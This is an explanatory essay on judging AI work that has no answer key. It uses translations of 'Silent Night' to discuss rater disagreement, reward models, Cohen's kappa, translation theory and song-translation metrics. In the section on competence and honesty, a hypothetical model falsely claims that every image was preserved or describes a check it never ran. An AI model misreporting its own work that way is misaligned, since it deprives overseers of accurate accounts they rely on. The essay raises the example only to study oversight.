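# Overseeing AI outputs when experts legitimately disagree about what is correct

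## What is the problem with judging AI work that has no answer key?

People usually judge an AI system by comparing its output with an answer they already accept as correct, called the *ground truth*. Many tasks that people now give to AI systems have no ground truth. Competent experts examine the same output carefully and still disagree about it, and no further fact shows who is right. This happens in literary translation, and especially in song translation, where the words have to carry a meaning and also fit a tune. Anyone overseeing an AI system on such work, such as a developer training it or a publisher buying from it, still needs to know whether it does the job well and whether its statements about the job are true.

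Joseph Mohr wrote the German words of "Silent Night" in 1816, and Franz Xaver Gruber set them to music in 1818. Suppose a model is asked for an English version of the first verse and returns something close to the literal translation in DW's *The story behind 'Silent Night'*, where the second line is "All are sleeping, alone and awake". Two skilled translators mark it. One pictures a reader following the text in a concert programme and passes the translation, because it keeps both the sleepers and the solitude of Mohr's line, "Alles schläft; einsam wacht" (everyone sleeps, someone keeps a lonely watch). The other pictures a choir and fails it, because the German line has six syllables and the English has nine, which leaves three syllables without a note of their own. Two lines later, "Lovely boy with curly hair" has seven syllables where the German has nine.

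The same two translators would swap verdicts on the version that most English speakers sing, which John Freeman Young published in 1859. His line "All is calm, all is bright" has the right number of syllables, six, but he left out the sleepers and added the brightness himself. The translators can agree on every syllable count and every missing image and still disagree about the verse, because they assume it has different purposes.

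Experts who share a purpose can also weigh the same qualities differently. Young replaced Mohr's curly-haired boy with an infant "so tender and mild", and Bettina Klein restored the curls in her 1998 translation for the Silent Night Museum in Salzburg. David Held and Joseph Herl explain at the Hymnology Archive that even in the nineteenth century Catholics and Lutherans questioned the picture of a curly-haired Jesus. A translator could therefore have reasons to keep the curls or to drop them. Disagreement is *legitimate* when experts reach different verdicts for either of these reasons and none of them has made a mistake.

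Researchers who evaluate song lyrics already design their measures around a particular purpose. In *Towards cross-cultural study of folksong lyrics with machine translation* (2026), lyrics are translated so that software can sort songs by topic. Native speakers therefore marked which source words matter for meaning, and a song's score is the share of those words translated correctly, regardless of the tune. *ARIA* (2026) is about writing new Cantonese lyrics to a melody rather than translating existing ones. Twelve Cantonese speakers rated singability, rhythm, the fit between spoken tones and melody, and two other qualities. A text could score very well on one of these scales and badly on the other.

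### What ground truth does in training and testing

Developers rely on accepted answers or human ratings at nearly every stage of developing a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that people supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance by running code or comparing a number with the accepted one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that all these methods depend on people who can reliably supply the supervision or design the checker.

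Averaging conflicting ratings hides the difference between a text that serves one purpose very well and a text that serves no purpose well. Suppose two translators rate translations of a verse from 1 to 5. A literal translation that gets a 5 and a 1 has the same average, 3, as a dull compromise that neither translator likes much and both rate 3.

Reward models have the same problem. If a share *p* of raters prefers version A to version B, a standard reward model learns a gap in reward of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If raters split evenly, the gap is zero, as if the versions were interchangeable. If seven raters in ten judge for reading, the gap is about 0.85 in favour of the literal version, and training steers the AI toward literal versions for everyone, including choirs. The result then depends on which raters the developer hired. The problem is smaller if the user states a purpose and the raters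 judge by it, but many requests don't include one.

In *Singing Timbre Popularity Assessment Based on Multimodal Large Foundation Model* (2025), two experts scored the same 30 sung performances. They gave identical scores for breath control 43.7% of the time and for emotional expression only 28.1% of the time. The paper concludes that a single ground-truth score is "a statistical fiction", but two raters are too few to establish that. Their scores were within one point of each other in 70% to 90% of cases, and the low exact agreement could also result from one of them scoring carelessly.

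### Three situations that look alike

An overseer who sees one pass and one fail does not yet know what kind of question the experts were answering.

A question without an answer key may still have one right answer that nobody can yet check. Mohr's German lyrics for "Silent Night" describe a "traute hochheilige Paar", a holy pair keeping watch. Young took the pair to be Mary and the child, but *traute* can mean "espoused", which would suggest Mary and Joseph. If Mohr had one pair in mind, then one reading of his intention is right, even if nobody can now establish which. Medicine has more pressing examples, and Yin and colleagues designed a method for them. It relies on the fact that a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease can often still rule out heart disease. They send each multiple-choice question to a randomly chosen specialist, who states only whether the answer is the option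 in that specialist's own field. They then count how often the AI system avoids the options that specialists have ruled out. With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70% (3 × 0.9 − 2). This arithmetic works only because each question has exactly one correct option.

Experts may instead disagree because some of them are wrong. For a long time people credited the melody of "Silent Night" to Haydn, Mozart or Schubert, until a manuscript in Mohr's handwriting, discovered in 1995, showed that Gruber composed it. Crediting Haydn is no longer a defensible view. Translators can be wrong in the same way when they misread a text. *Lockig* means "curly", so a translator who insists that the German never mentions the child's hair is mistaken, however distinguished they are.

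A question can also have several defensible answers, as with whether the literal verse is a good translation. Neither more evidence about Mohr nor a better dictionary would settle that. In skopos theory, the main standard for judging a translation is its purpose. The translation scholar Guerberof Arenas, in a 2025 article from the University of Groningen, likewise writes that whether a translation is appropriate depends partly on its purpose and target group.

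A developer who mistakes legitimate disagreement for error will train raters until they agree, and will end up with a consistent score for an arbitrary preference. But if the developer puts every dispute down to taste, the misreading of *lockig* will get through. A single verse can contain all of these kinds of dispute, so an overseer has to sort them point by point rather than by whole text or field.

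### Competence and honesty

*Competence* is how well a model can do a task. *Honesty* is whether its statements, including those about its own work, match what it has grounds to believe.

Suppose a publisher asks a model for a singable verse and receives one as good as Young's, with the note "Every image in the original is preserved." The verse is good, but the note is false because the curls are missing. Now suppose the publisher instead receives the literal version, with the note "The meaning is close, but lines two and four do not fit the melody." This is a poor singable translation, but the note is accurate, and the publisher can use it to decide what to do next.

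A false note does not prove dishonesty, because the model may just have compared the two texts badly. The case for dishonesty is much stronger if the model's working lists the curls among the things to drop, or if the note describes a line-by-line check that the model never ran. Two translators who will never agree about the verse can still agree that the note is false, which helps the overseer.

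### Rubrics, AI judges and scalable oversight

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. A rubric for the carol might give three points for keeping the sleepers and five for matching the syllables of the melody. Those weights suit a choir but make no sense for a concert programme, so choosing them can settle a dispute about purpose without anyone noticing the dispute.

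An *AI judge* is a language model that scores the outputs of AI systems or of people, often using a rubric supplied by developers. It costs far less than an expert and can read thousands of pages in a day. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for translating novels in which AI judges reviewed each translated passage for faithfulness, voice and style, and sent passages with major problems back for revision. Readers still leaned toward the published human translations, although every automatic measure scored the machine translations higher.

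*Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check themselves. In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In recursive task decomposition, people check small pieces of a job that is too big to check whole. These methods are usually meant for cases where a right answer exists but the supervisor is too weak to recognise it. With the carol, the supervisors may be as expert as anyone alive, but there is no single right answer.

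### Measuring how far raters agree

An overseer needs to know how large a disagreement is before explaining it, and the obvious measure is misleading. Suppose two raters judge the same ten translations and each passes eight.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A passes** | 7 | 1 |
| **Rater A fails** | 1 | 1 |

They agree on eight of the ten, so raw agreement is 80%. But two raters who each passed 80% of texts at random, without reading them, would also agree often. Both would pass a given text with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

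kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had passed only five of the ten, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works for any number of raters and for other scales, including ordered ones, where a 4 and a 5 count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

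Correcting for chance makes the singing experts' agreement within one point in 70% of cases less impressive than it sounds. On a five-point scale, for example, two people choosing each score with equal probability would match 20% of the time and come within one point of each other 52% of the time. Kappa and alpha measure how much raters disagree, but not why. A kappa of 0.375 can come from careless raters or from two excellent translators with different audiences in mind.

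### AI literary translation is already on sale

Amazon's Kindle Translate service translates e-books for self-publishing authors, and Amazon sells the translations. According to Amazon's announcement (2025, updated June 2026), thousands of authors have used the service, which now works between English and five other languages. Amazon says it automatically evaluates every translation "for accuracy and quality" before publication, but it does not define quality in the announcement. Authors could preview a translation but not edit it, according to Amazon's *Beta* help page, and a preview is of little use to an author who cannot read the target language.

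In December 2025 the French literary translators' association, ATLF (2025), said that Harlequin was dropping its translators, collection by collection, in favour of an agency whose freelancers correct machine output. HarperCollins France, Harlequin's French publisher, confirmed to Publishers Weekly (2026) that it was "conducting tests" with the agency, but denied that it had translated any collection by machine alone. Facchini (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, reports that around a third of the 1,785 respondents to a 2026 survey by the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations had been offered such correcting work, and that most of those offered it had declined.

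A case from July 2026 shows both error and legitimate disagreement. Within hours of the Tokyo release of Haruki Murakami's novel *The Tale of KAHO*, a Chinese student posted an unlicensed AI translation, according to Sixth Tone's *Did AI Find Murakami's Voice?* (2026). It had cost less than two dollars, and no human had read it. The student soon found that the heroine's nicknames changed from passage to passage, which is a clear error. Two human translators withdrew their own version because they thought the AI's wording was almost perfectly faithful to the Japanese. But one of them, who uses the name Nanshan Youlu, also said that human translators never match the original word for word, because they read the whole book, build an interpretation and make every sentence serve it. On that view, the AI translation's fidelity could be its great merit or a sign that it had no interpretation.

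## Is there such a thing as a correct translation?

Someone judging the AI version of Murakami's novel could compare it with the Japanese text or ask whether it works as a novel for Chinese readers. Translation scholars have built theories around both ideas. In *equivalence* theories, a translation is correct when it has the same value as its source in some respect, such as meaning, effect or form. In *skopos theory* (from the Greek for "aim"), a translation is correct when it serves its purpose for its audience. The two approaches are more similar than their supporters' disputes suggest.

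### Equivalence with the source

The linguist Roman Jakobson, in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), called "equivalence in difference" the cardinal problem of language. Single words seldom match across languages. The English word "cheese" includes cottage cheese but the Russian *syr* does not, so a Russian can ask for "cheese and cottage cheese". Jakobson looked instead for equivalence between whole messages. He thought a translator could convey any factual content in any language, if necessary by borrowing a word, inventing one or explaining at length.

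Grammar can also force a translator to specify something the original leaves open. An English speaker can say "I hired a worker" without revealing the worker's sex, but a Russian translator has to pick a masculine or a feminine noun. If the rest of the text doesn't reveal the worker's sex, two translators can choose differently without either having misread the English. Jakobson concluded that all languages can convey the same things and differ mainly in what they require speakers to convey.

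He made an exception for poetry, where sound and grammar carry part of the meaning. "The translator is a betrayer" keeps the literal meaning of the Italian saying *Traduttore, traditore* but loses the play on sounds that makes the saying worth repeating. He wrote that poetry is untranslatable by definition and allows only "creative transposition".

Eugene Nida, a linguist who worked on Bible translation, distinguished two kinds of equivalence in *Principles of Correspondence* (1964). In *formal equivalence*, the translator reproduces the form and content of the original as closely as possible, translating idioms literally and explaining them in notes. In *dynamic equivalence*, the translator tries to give new readers substantially the same relationship to the message that the first readers had.

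Formal translation and translation for equivalent effect can render the same phrase very differently. In Romans 16:16, Paul tells the Christians in Rome to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains in a footnote that it was a customary greeting. J. B. Phillips, aiming at an equivalent effect, wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around". Although both translators understood the Greek, the handshake would mislead a student of early Christian customs, and the kiss might puzzle a congregation looking for an instruction it can follow.

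Nida accepted both kinds and wrote that there will always be "a variety of valid answers" to whether a translation is good. He still thought some translations were wrong, such as turning "demon possessed" into "mentally distressed". He listed this as an error even for a translator who wants natural modern English, because it misrepresents life in the ancient world.

Dynamic equivalence is hard to use as a test, because someone has to establish what the original effect was. Nida admitted that translators are not always sure how the first audience responded. *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (Reiß and Vermeer, 2014) notes that Goethe's *Faust* no longer affects even German readers as it did his contemporaries, partly because so many of its lines have become familiar quotations. *Translation Quality Assessment* (House, 2001) adds that researchers have tried to measure readers'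 responses with reading-aloud and rating tests, but none captured the quality of a translation.

Werner Koller, in a German textbook of 1979, split equivalence further. Pym (1997), in *Koller's Äquivalenz*, reviews his five kinds:

- *denotative*: the translation refers to the same things in the world
- *connotative*: it has the same associations and level of style
- *text-normative*: it follows the norms for texts of its kind
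- *pragmatic*: it suits the people who will read it
- *formal*: it has the same aesthetic features, such as rhyme or metre

A translator can rarely achieve all five kinds of equivalence, so Koller asked for a ranking for each text. Five criteria allow 120 rankings, and Pym notes that Koller said very little about how to find the right one. For "Silent Night", a choir would rank formal equivalence near the top, while the reader of a concert programme would rank denotative equivalence there. Pym suggests that the purpose of the translation could determine the ranking. Koller's scheme would then need something like skopos theory to complete it.

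### House's overt and covert translations

House turned equivalence into a procedure for assessing translation quality. The assessor describes the source text's *field* (its subject and how specialised it is), *tenor* (the relationship between writer and reader) and *mode* (whether it is spoken or written, and how far the audience takes part). The assessor also identifies the genre and uses all of these to work out the text's function. The assessor then analyses the translation in the same way to find where it differs from the source.

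Whether a difference is a fault depends on the type of translation. An *overt* translation, such as a wartime speech translated for historians, is openly a translation, and House describes its readers as able to "eavesdrop" on a text meant for other people. A *covert* translation, such as a good translation of a washing-machine manual, works in the new culture as if someone had written it there.

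| What the assessor compares | Overt translation | Covert translation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Should be equivalent | May differ |
| Field, tenor and mode | Should be equivalent | May differ |
| Genre | Should be equivalent | Should be equivalent |
| Function | Gives readers access to the original's function | Has the same function as the original |

In a covert translation the translator may apply what House calls a *cultural filter*, changing the text to suit the new readers' conventions. House wants evidence for these changes, such as studies that found German and English speakers have different preferences about directness. Without evidence like this, the translator should assume that the two cultures are compatible.

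House calls equivalence "the fundamental criterion of translation quality", but she thinks the right type of translation depends on the reasons for translating, the intended readers and publishers' policies as well as the source text. In her view, linguistic analysis can show exactly what a translator changed and give grounds for a judgement, but it cannot by itself establish whether the result is good or bad.

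### Skopos theory starts from the purpose

Katharina Reiß classified texts by their purpose. An *informative* text conveys content, an *expressive* text conveys it in an artistic form, and an *operative* text is meant to persuade people to act. Songs belong to a fourth type, *multimedial*, in which the words depend on music or pictures. A multimedial text can also be informative, expressive or operative.

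Reiß illustrated this with a line attributed to King Francis I of France: "Souvent femme varie, bien fol est qui s'y fie." In a history book, a plain version is enough: "Woman is fickle; he who trusts her, a fool." Victor Hugo used the line in a play, and an English translator of the play turned it into verse: "Changeful women, constant never, / He's a fool who trusts her ever." *Souvent* means "often", so "never" and "ever" are liberties, but they give an actor a rhyme. A French wine advertisement used the first half of the line and added that Postillon wines never change. Few Germans would recognise Francis I, so her German version alludes to a famous aria from Verdi's *Rigoletto* about deceitful women's hearts, and promises that the wine will never deceive you.

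In all three cases the translation keeps the function of the text it comes from. Hans Vermeer, who founded skopos theory in the 1970s, argued that it need not. Translating is an action, people act for purposes, and so the purpose of a translation determines what the translator should do. Reiß and Vermeer write this as

Trl. = *f*(sk)

where "Trl." is the translation and "sk" its skopos. The purpose depends in turn on the intended audience. If the aim is to present the opening of Genesis as a magical text, the sound of the words matters more than their meaning. If the aim is to inform, the meaning comes first. Vermeer concluded that no text has one translation that is *the* translation.

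The book then ranks its main requirements:

1. The translation should serve its purpose.
2. It should be coherent for its audience, meaning that they can make sense of it in their own situation.
3. It should be coherent with the source text. This is the *fidelity* rule.

A translator follows each rule as far as the higher-ranked rules allow. One of the book's examples of failed coherence comes from the *Odyssey*. In several published translations, a servant folds a tunic and hangs it on a peg, where it would immediately unfold. The translators matched the words but overlooked the physical action, which makes sense if she hung the tunic over something like a rail.

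Fidelity comes last, but it may still matter a great deal, because close imitation can itself be the purpose. According to student notes from the University of Mainz (2018), Vermeer made this point. Reiß and Vermeer call a translation *adequate* when the translator's choices consistently fit its purpose. They treat equivalence as a special case of adequacy, required when the translation has to serve the same function as the original. Peter Low later applied skopos theory to singable translation.

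Their account of success is less useful to someone assessing quality. They count an act of communication as successful if nobody protests. But readers of a translation don't usually compare it with the source, so they have little chance to notice its errors and protest. The book concedes that some deficient translations have become bestsellers.

Christiane Nord, who studied with both scholars and translated their book into English, added a moral requirement. *Function plus Loyalty* (Nord, 2007) presents *loyalty* as a corrective to "radical functionalism". Unlike fidelity, which is a relationship between texts, loyalty is something translators owe to people, namely the author, the client and the readers. Readers have expectations about what a translation is, and Nord argues that a translator who departs from them should tell readers what has changed and why.

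Nord (2018), in *A functional typology of translation*, draws on House and Reiß to distinguish *documentary* from *instrumental* translation. A documentary translation of a German obituary shows English readers how Germans write obituaries, while an instrumental one reports the death in the form they expect from an English newspaper.

### Moving the reader or moving the author

The philosopher Friedrich Schleiermacher described a similar choice in an 1813 lecture. A translator can move the reader towards the author or move the author towards the reader. Schleiermacher preferred to move the reader. Lawrence Venuti, in *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), called the two strategies *foreignization* and *domestication*. He argued that the English-speaking book trade rewards translations so fluent that readers forget about the translator, and that this fluency conceals how foreign the original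 is.

For Venuti, a smooth style can be a fault. Nida, by contrast, quotes with approval J. B. Phillips's test that a real translation "should not read like translation at all". An assessor who uses that test will mark down a deliberately foreignizing translation for the effect its translator intended.

There is a good argument against foreignizing. Reiß and Vermeer observe that the original usually sounded natural to its own readers, so a translation that sounds strange gives a false impression of it. A foreignizer can answer that a natural-sounding translation also misleads, because it suggests that the author shared the reader's language and habits. I see no neutral way to measure which false impression is worse. Two translators who both want to give general readers a good English edition of the same novel could still disagree about this, so agreeing on a purpose does not always settle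 the argument.

### Objections to skopos theory

Many critics have complained that skopos theory lets almost any text count as a translation. Koller wrote that the theory made the contours of translation "steadily vaguer". House objects that if the original is only an "offer of information", as Reiß and Vermeer put it, the translator is free to refuse the offer. She calls a children's edition or a summary of a foreign book a *version*, and keeps the word "translation" for texts that aim at functional equivalence. Reiß and Vermeer would call the children's edition a translation that is adequate but not equivalent.

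Both sides can agree on what the translator cut and whether children enjoy the result, so much of this dispute is about whether to call it a translation. However, in informal interviews with thirty German speakers at the University of Hamburg, House found that people think of a translation as a reproduction of comparable value. The sample is small, but it suggests that someone who buys a "translation" and gets an abridgement has a fair complaint. The fidelity rule offers only a partial defence, since it ranks last. Pym argues that Koller's critics never produced a good working definition of what is *not* a translation.

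Literature raises a different difficulty, because a novel or poem does not seem to have one purpose. Vermeer's theory does not require it to, because the purpose belongs to the translation. He pointed out that people today read *Don Quixote* for different reasons from Cervantes' contemporaries, and he allowed different translations, and even different passages, to have different purposes. A publisher can decide to produce a literal version for students or an edition for the stage. This reply works well for such specific jobs, but "a good literary translation" is too vague a purpose to decide between two careful renderings of a sentence. House similarly complains that the theory never explains precisely what a function is or how to work out which wording would achieve it.

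The most serious worry is that a client's wishes could excuse distortion. Reiß and Vermeer say that "the end justifies the means", although they add that purposes must be justifiable. They discuss a German translation of Pedro Antonio de Alarcón's short novel *El sombrero de tres picos*. Alarcón wrote in his foreword that he wanted to tell a bawdy folktale without offending anyone, but the translator made it bawdy again. A character who shouts in the original that he needs no advice shouts in the translation that he shits on it. Reiß and Vermeer say the translation is not equivalent to the original but is adequate to the translator's goal.

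Nord's loyalty principle gives a reason to object. Nord introduced it to set an ethical limit on the purposes a translator may adopt for a source text. The German translator overrode an intention that Alarcón had stated in print, and readers who knew only the German would blame Alarcón for the vulgarity. A preface explaining the change would address the deception, though perhaps not the wrong to the author. The principle has no formula for cases where the author, client and readers want incompatible things, but it does make it harder to defend a translation merely by saying that the client asked for it.

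Skopos theory can guide a translator only once someone has chosen the purpose, such as performance by a choir. Nord (2005) notes that whoever commissions a translation may have aims that neither the author nor the readers share. Having to make this choice is a limit of the theory, but equivalence theorists also have to choose which kind of equivalence to put first. Skopos theory at least makes the choice explicit, and a client can record it in a *translation brief*, a set of instructions stating the purpose, audience and constraints. Researchers have begun giving such briefs to AI models.

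### Quine's case that no fact settles the matter

The philosopher W. V. Quine questioned whether a source text means something definite. Everyone so far has assumed that it does, even if translators disagree about what to preserve. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. If "gavagai" meant one of those, the speaker could have used it on exactly the same occasions.

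Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Jakobson had similarly noticed that pointing at a box of Camembert cannot teach someone whether "cheese" means that box, Camembert in general or any milk product. His solution was to explain the word using other words. Quine's linguist cannot rely on that, because those words need translating too. Suppose the linguist asks whether this gavagai is the *same* as that one. A rival who thinks "gavagai" means "rabbit part" can translate the word for "same" as "belongs to the same animal as", and will predict the same answers.

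Quine concluded that linguists could write translation manuals that conflict with each other and yet fit everything speakers are disposed to say. He thought that even complete evidence of what speakers would say couldn't settle which manual was right, because there was no further fact that made one of them correct.

Noam Chomsky replied that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and that Quine had given no reason to think linguistics is worse off than physics. Quine answered that knowing all the truths of physics would still leave open the choice between translation manuals. That answer will not persuade anyone who thinks facts about speakers' minds or brains could settle what the speakers mean.

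Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the way words combine can count against the stranger translations. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", speakers should accept "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If they accept the phrase only for white rabbits, "rabbit" is the simpler explanation. A defender of Quine can retranslate "white" to fit, but each such repair makes the manual more contrived. John Searle objected in 1987 that speakers know from their own case whether they mean rabbits or rabbit parts. He thought that if Quine's assumptions imply otherwise, we should give up the assumption that meaning consists only in outward behaviour.

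Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but people can judge a translation without settling it. Quine's rival manuals all have to fit how people actually speak. A manual that translated *lockig* as "straight" would not fit, because German speakers use the word for curly hair. The translators who argue about "Silent Night" agree that the German mentions curly hair but disagree about whether an English carol has to, which is not a dispute between rival manuals.

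### What a judge can still call wrong

Even if correctness depends on a translation's purpose, a translation can be plainly wrong for that purpose. Reiß and Vermeer discuss a sign beside German railway tracks, *Überschreiten der Geleise verboten*. "It is forbidden to cross the lines" conveys the information but reads oddly on an English sign, where "Don't cross the lines" would be normal. A translator working for a railway should choose the normal wording, though someone explaining the German grammar to students might prefer the first. A purpose can also leave several good answers open, as when two singable translations of a verse fit the tune equally well but keep different images.

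Some mistakes are wrong for every plausible purpose, leaving aside unusual ones such as showing a class a bad translation. Nida warns about "false friends", words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. The French *demander* usually means "to ask", so a translator who turns a polite request into a demand fails scholars, casual readers and singers. Leaving out the curls in "Silent Night", by contrast, is a mistake only for some purposes.

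That leaves room for legitimate disagreement about a translation's purpose and how to weigh its qualities, but a choice can still be wrong. If the brief says that a choir will sing the text, a translator who delivers elegant but unsingable prose has ignored the instructions. If a user asks an AI model only for "a translation", a judge can't fail either a literal version or a singable one on that ground. The judge can still check whether the output identifies which kind of version it is and what was given up, as Nord would ask of a human translator.

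## Which parts of a song translation can be checked?

If a judge knows that a choir will sing a translation, some faults are easy to point out, such as a line with too many syllables. Others are harder to prove, such as a phrase that sounds slightly stiff. Peter Low, a New Zealand scholar who also translates songs, separated these qualities in his *pentathlon principle*. He compares the translator of a singable song to a pentathlete, who competes in five dissimilar events and tries for the best total:

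- *singability*: how comfortably a singer can sing the words to this melody
- *sense*: how much of the original meaning survives
- *naturalness*: whether the words sound like normal usage in the new language
- *rhythm*: whether the syllables and stresses fit the music
- *rhyme*: whether the lines rhyme, and how well

Translators still use this principle. *Collaboration in making singable translations of song* (2025) describes how a team used it to translate about fifty songs by the Brazilian composer Noel Rosa into English.

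### Why Low asks for a good total

*Translating Songs that Rhyme* (Low, 2008) argues against strict rules, such as always rhyming perfectly or never changing the number of syllables. A translator who rigidly obeys one rule usually makes the translation worse in some other way. In an 1895 English version of Schubert's song cycle *Die schöne Müllerin*, Theodore Baker needed a rhyme for "today" and wrote "One word then prythee say". "Prythee" was already archaic, and its first syllable falls on a long, stressed note. Low would rather accept a weaker rhyme, because "losing two points here may prevent the loss of five elsewhere".

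He tried out the scoring on six lines from another song in the cycle, in three English versions.

| Event | Baker | Heiberg | Kirchberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singability | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Sense | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Naturalness | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Rhythm | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Rhyme | 6 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Total | 28 | 33.7 | 38.7 |

Baker lost points for singability partly because the two *t*'s in "soft to" run together, and for sense because he added nymphs that are not in the German. Low considers 40 a real success, and he points out that these are one person's scores for a small fragment. But if his scores are right, Kirchberger's version does at least as well as the others in every event, so no weighting could put another version ahead of it. The weights matter when one version is better in some events and worse in others.

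Low says that a text that transfers none of the sense isn't a translation, and that translators whose versions nobody can sing have wasted their time, so he can't mean that only the total counts. A natural, rhyming, singable text about something else entirely could total 40, with ten in each of four events and zero for sense. An assessor who adds up the points would therefore also need to set a minimum for sense and for singability.

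### How the purpose changes the weights

A translator doesn't have to make a singable version at all. The translation scholar Johan Franzon lists five options:

1. Leave the song untranslated.
2. Translate the words without taking the music into account.
3. Write new words to the tune, with no obvious connection to the old ones.
4. Translate the words and change the music to fit them.
5. Fit the translation to the existing music.

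In an article for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, Hsu presents Franzon's list alongside Low's division of song translations into translations, adaptations and replacement texts. On Franzon's list, the literal "Silent Night" fits the second option and John Freeman Young's carol fits the fifth. If a client asked for completely new words, a judge has no reason to deduct points for lost meaning.

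Translations can serve several purposes even at a single concert. *Oh for Heaven's Sake, Do I Need to Explain This Really?* (Campbell, 2023) studied audiences at a 2019 Oxford festival of art songs, which are poems set to classical music. People with a printed programme can read the whole poem before the singer starts, so sense and naturalness matter most and the syllable count hardly matters. Surtitles appear on a screen during the performance and usually have room for only a couple of lines, so they need to be brief. Brevity isn't one of Low's five events, and Low thinks rhyme in surtitles would be "bizarre and distracting".

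All five events count when someone sings the translation, but the rules depend on the singer. Low says a hymn for an untrained congregation needs exactly the right number of syllables, because nobody rehearses it. A professional can learn to sing two notes on one syllable, or to leave out a repeated note. Low would allow both in many songs, although he quotes the translator Henry Drinker, who called changing the music for the translator's convenience "akin to blasphemy".

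Audiences also disagree about which kind of translation they want. Of the regular concertgoers who answered Campbell's questionnaire, 88.4% thought it important that singers use the original language. The study's newcomers overwhelmingly supported sung translations, though there were only five of them. One regular preferred one translator's programme translations, which had "little bits of the poetry", to another's closer versions, but accepted that there was an argument for closeness. Both translators were writing for the same purpose, a printed programme.

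### Three formulas

Štěpánková and Rosa (2025), in *Song Lyrics Adaptations*, proposed an automatic measure for each of Low's five events. For rhythm they use *syllable distance*, which Haven Kim and colleagues had introduced in 2023. If a song has *n* lines, and a line has *s* syllables in the original and *t* in the translation, then

syllable distance = (1 / 2*n*) × the sum over all lines of ( |*s* − *t*| / *s* + |*s* − *t*| / *t* )

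A distance of 0 means every line has the same number of syllables as the original. Dividing by line length makes one missing syllable count more in a short line than in a long one.

For rhyme they list every pair of lines that rhyme with each other and calculate a *Jaccard index*, which measures how much two lists overlap:

rhyme overlap = pairs that rhyme in both texts / pairs that rhyme in at least one text

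Suppose the original rhymes line 1 with line 3 and line 2 with line 4, and the translator keeps only the second rhyme. One pair rhymes in both texts and two pairs rhyme in at least one, so the overlap is 0.5. Low considers it sensible to drop the first rhyme in such a verse because listeners notice the closing rhyme much more, but the formula gives both rhymes equal weight.

For singability, Štěpánková and Rosa devised the *consonant-cluster and vowel-openness distance*, or CCVO distance. Singers find it awkward to get through many consonants in a row, or to sing a vowel that keeps the mouth nearly closed where the melody wants an open one. A program therefore turns each line into a code. It writes C wherever three or more consonants come together and N where they don't, and marks each vowel as open (OO), mid (VO) or closed (VV). It then counts the single-character edits needed to turn one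 code into the other:

CCVO distance = (1 / *n*) × the sum over all lines of ( edits / length of the original line's code )

In one of their examples, the English line "Pressure that'll tip" has the code NVONVONOONVONVVN, and its Czech translation has NOONVONOONVONVVN. The codes differ in one of their 16 characters, so the distance is 1/16, or about 0.06.

### Scoring "Silent Night"

The table shows the first verse of "Stille Nacht", without the repeat of the last line, and the number of syllables in each line. In the literal version, the second and fourth lines come from DW's translation, and the others are just as plain.

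| Mohr, 1816 | Young, 1859 | Literal version |
|---|---|---|
| Stille Nacht! Heilige Nacht! (7) | Silent night! Holy night! (6) | Silent night, holy night, (6) |
| Alles schläft; einsam wacht (6) | All is calm, all is bright (6) | All are sleeping, alone and awake (9) |
| Nur das traute hochheilige Paar. (9) | Round yon Virgin Mother and Child! (8) | Only the dear, most holy pair. (8) |
| Holder Knabe im lockigen Haar, (9) | Holy Infant, so tender and mild, (9) | Lovely boy with curly hair, (7) |
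| Schlaf in himmlischer Ruh! (6) | Sleep in heavenly peace! (6) | Sleep in heavenly peace. (6) |

Young's lines differ from Mohr's by one syllable in the first line and one in the third. With five lines, 2*n* is 10, so his syllable distance is

(1/7 + 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/8) / 10 ≈ 0.055

The literal version differs in four lines:

(1/7 + 1/6 + 3/6 + 3/9 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 2/9 + 2/7) / 10 ≈ 0.189

Mohr rhymes *Nacht* with *wacht* and *Paar* with *Haar*. Young rhymes the same pairs of lines, so his overlap is 2/2, or 1. The literal version loses the first rhyme but keeps the second because "pair" and "hair" happen to resemble the German words, so its overlap is 1/2.

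Neither formula measures meaning. A simple way to check meaning is to list what Mohr's verse contains: a silent night, a holy night, everyone asleep, a lonely watch, a holy pair, a lovely boy, his curly hair and the wish that he sleep in heavenly peace. The literal version keeps all eight. Young's version keeps five and omits the sleepers, the lonely watch and the curls.

| | Young | Literal version |
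|---|---|---|
| Syllable distance (lower is better) | 0.055 | 0.189 |
| Rhyme overlap (higher is better) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of Mohr's content kept | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The literal version is better for a concert programme, and also for surtitles, since it is only one syllable longer in total than Young's verse. Young's version is better for a choir.

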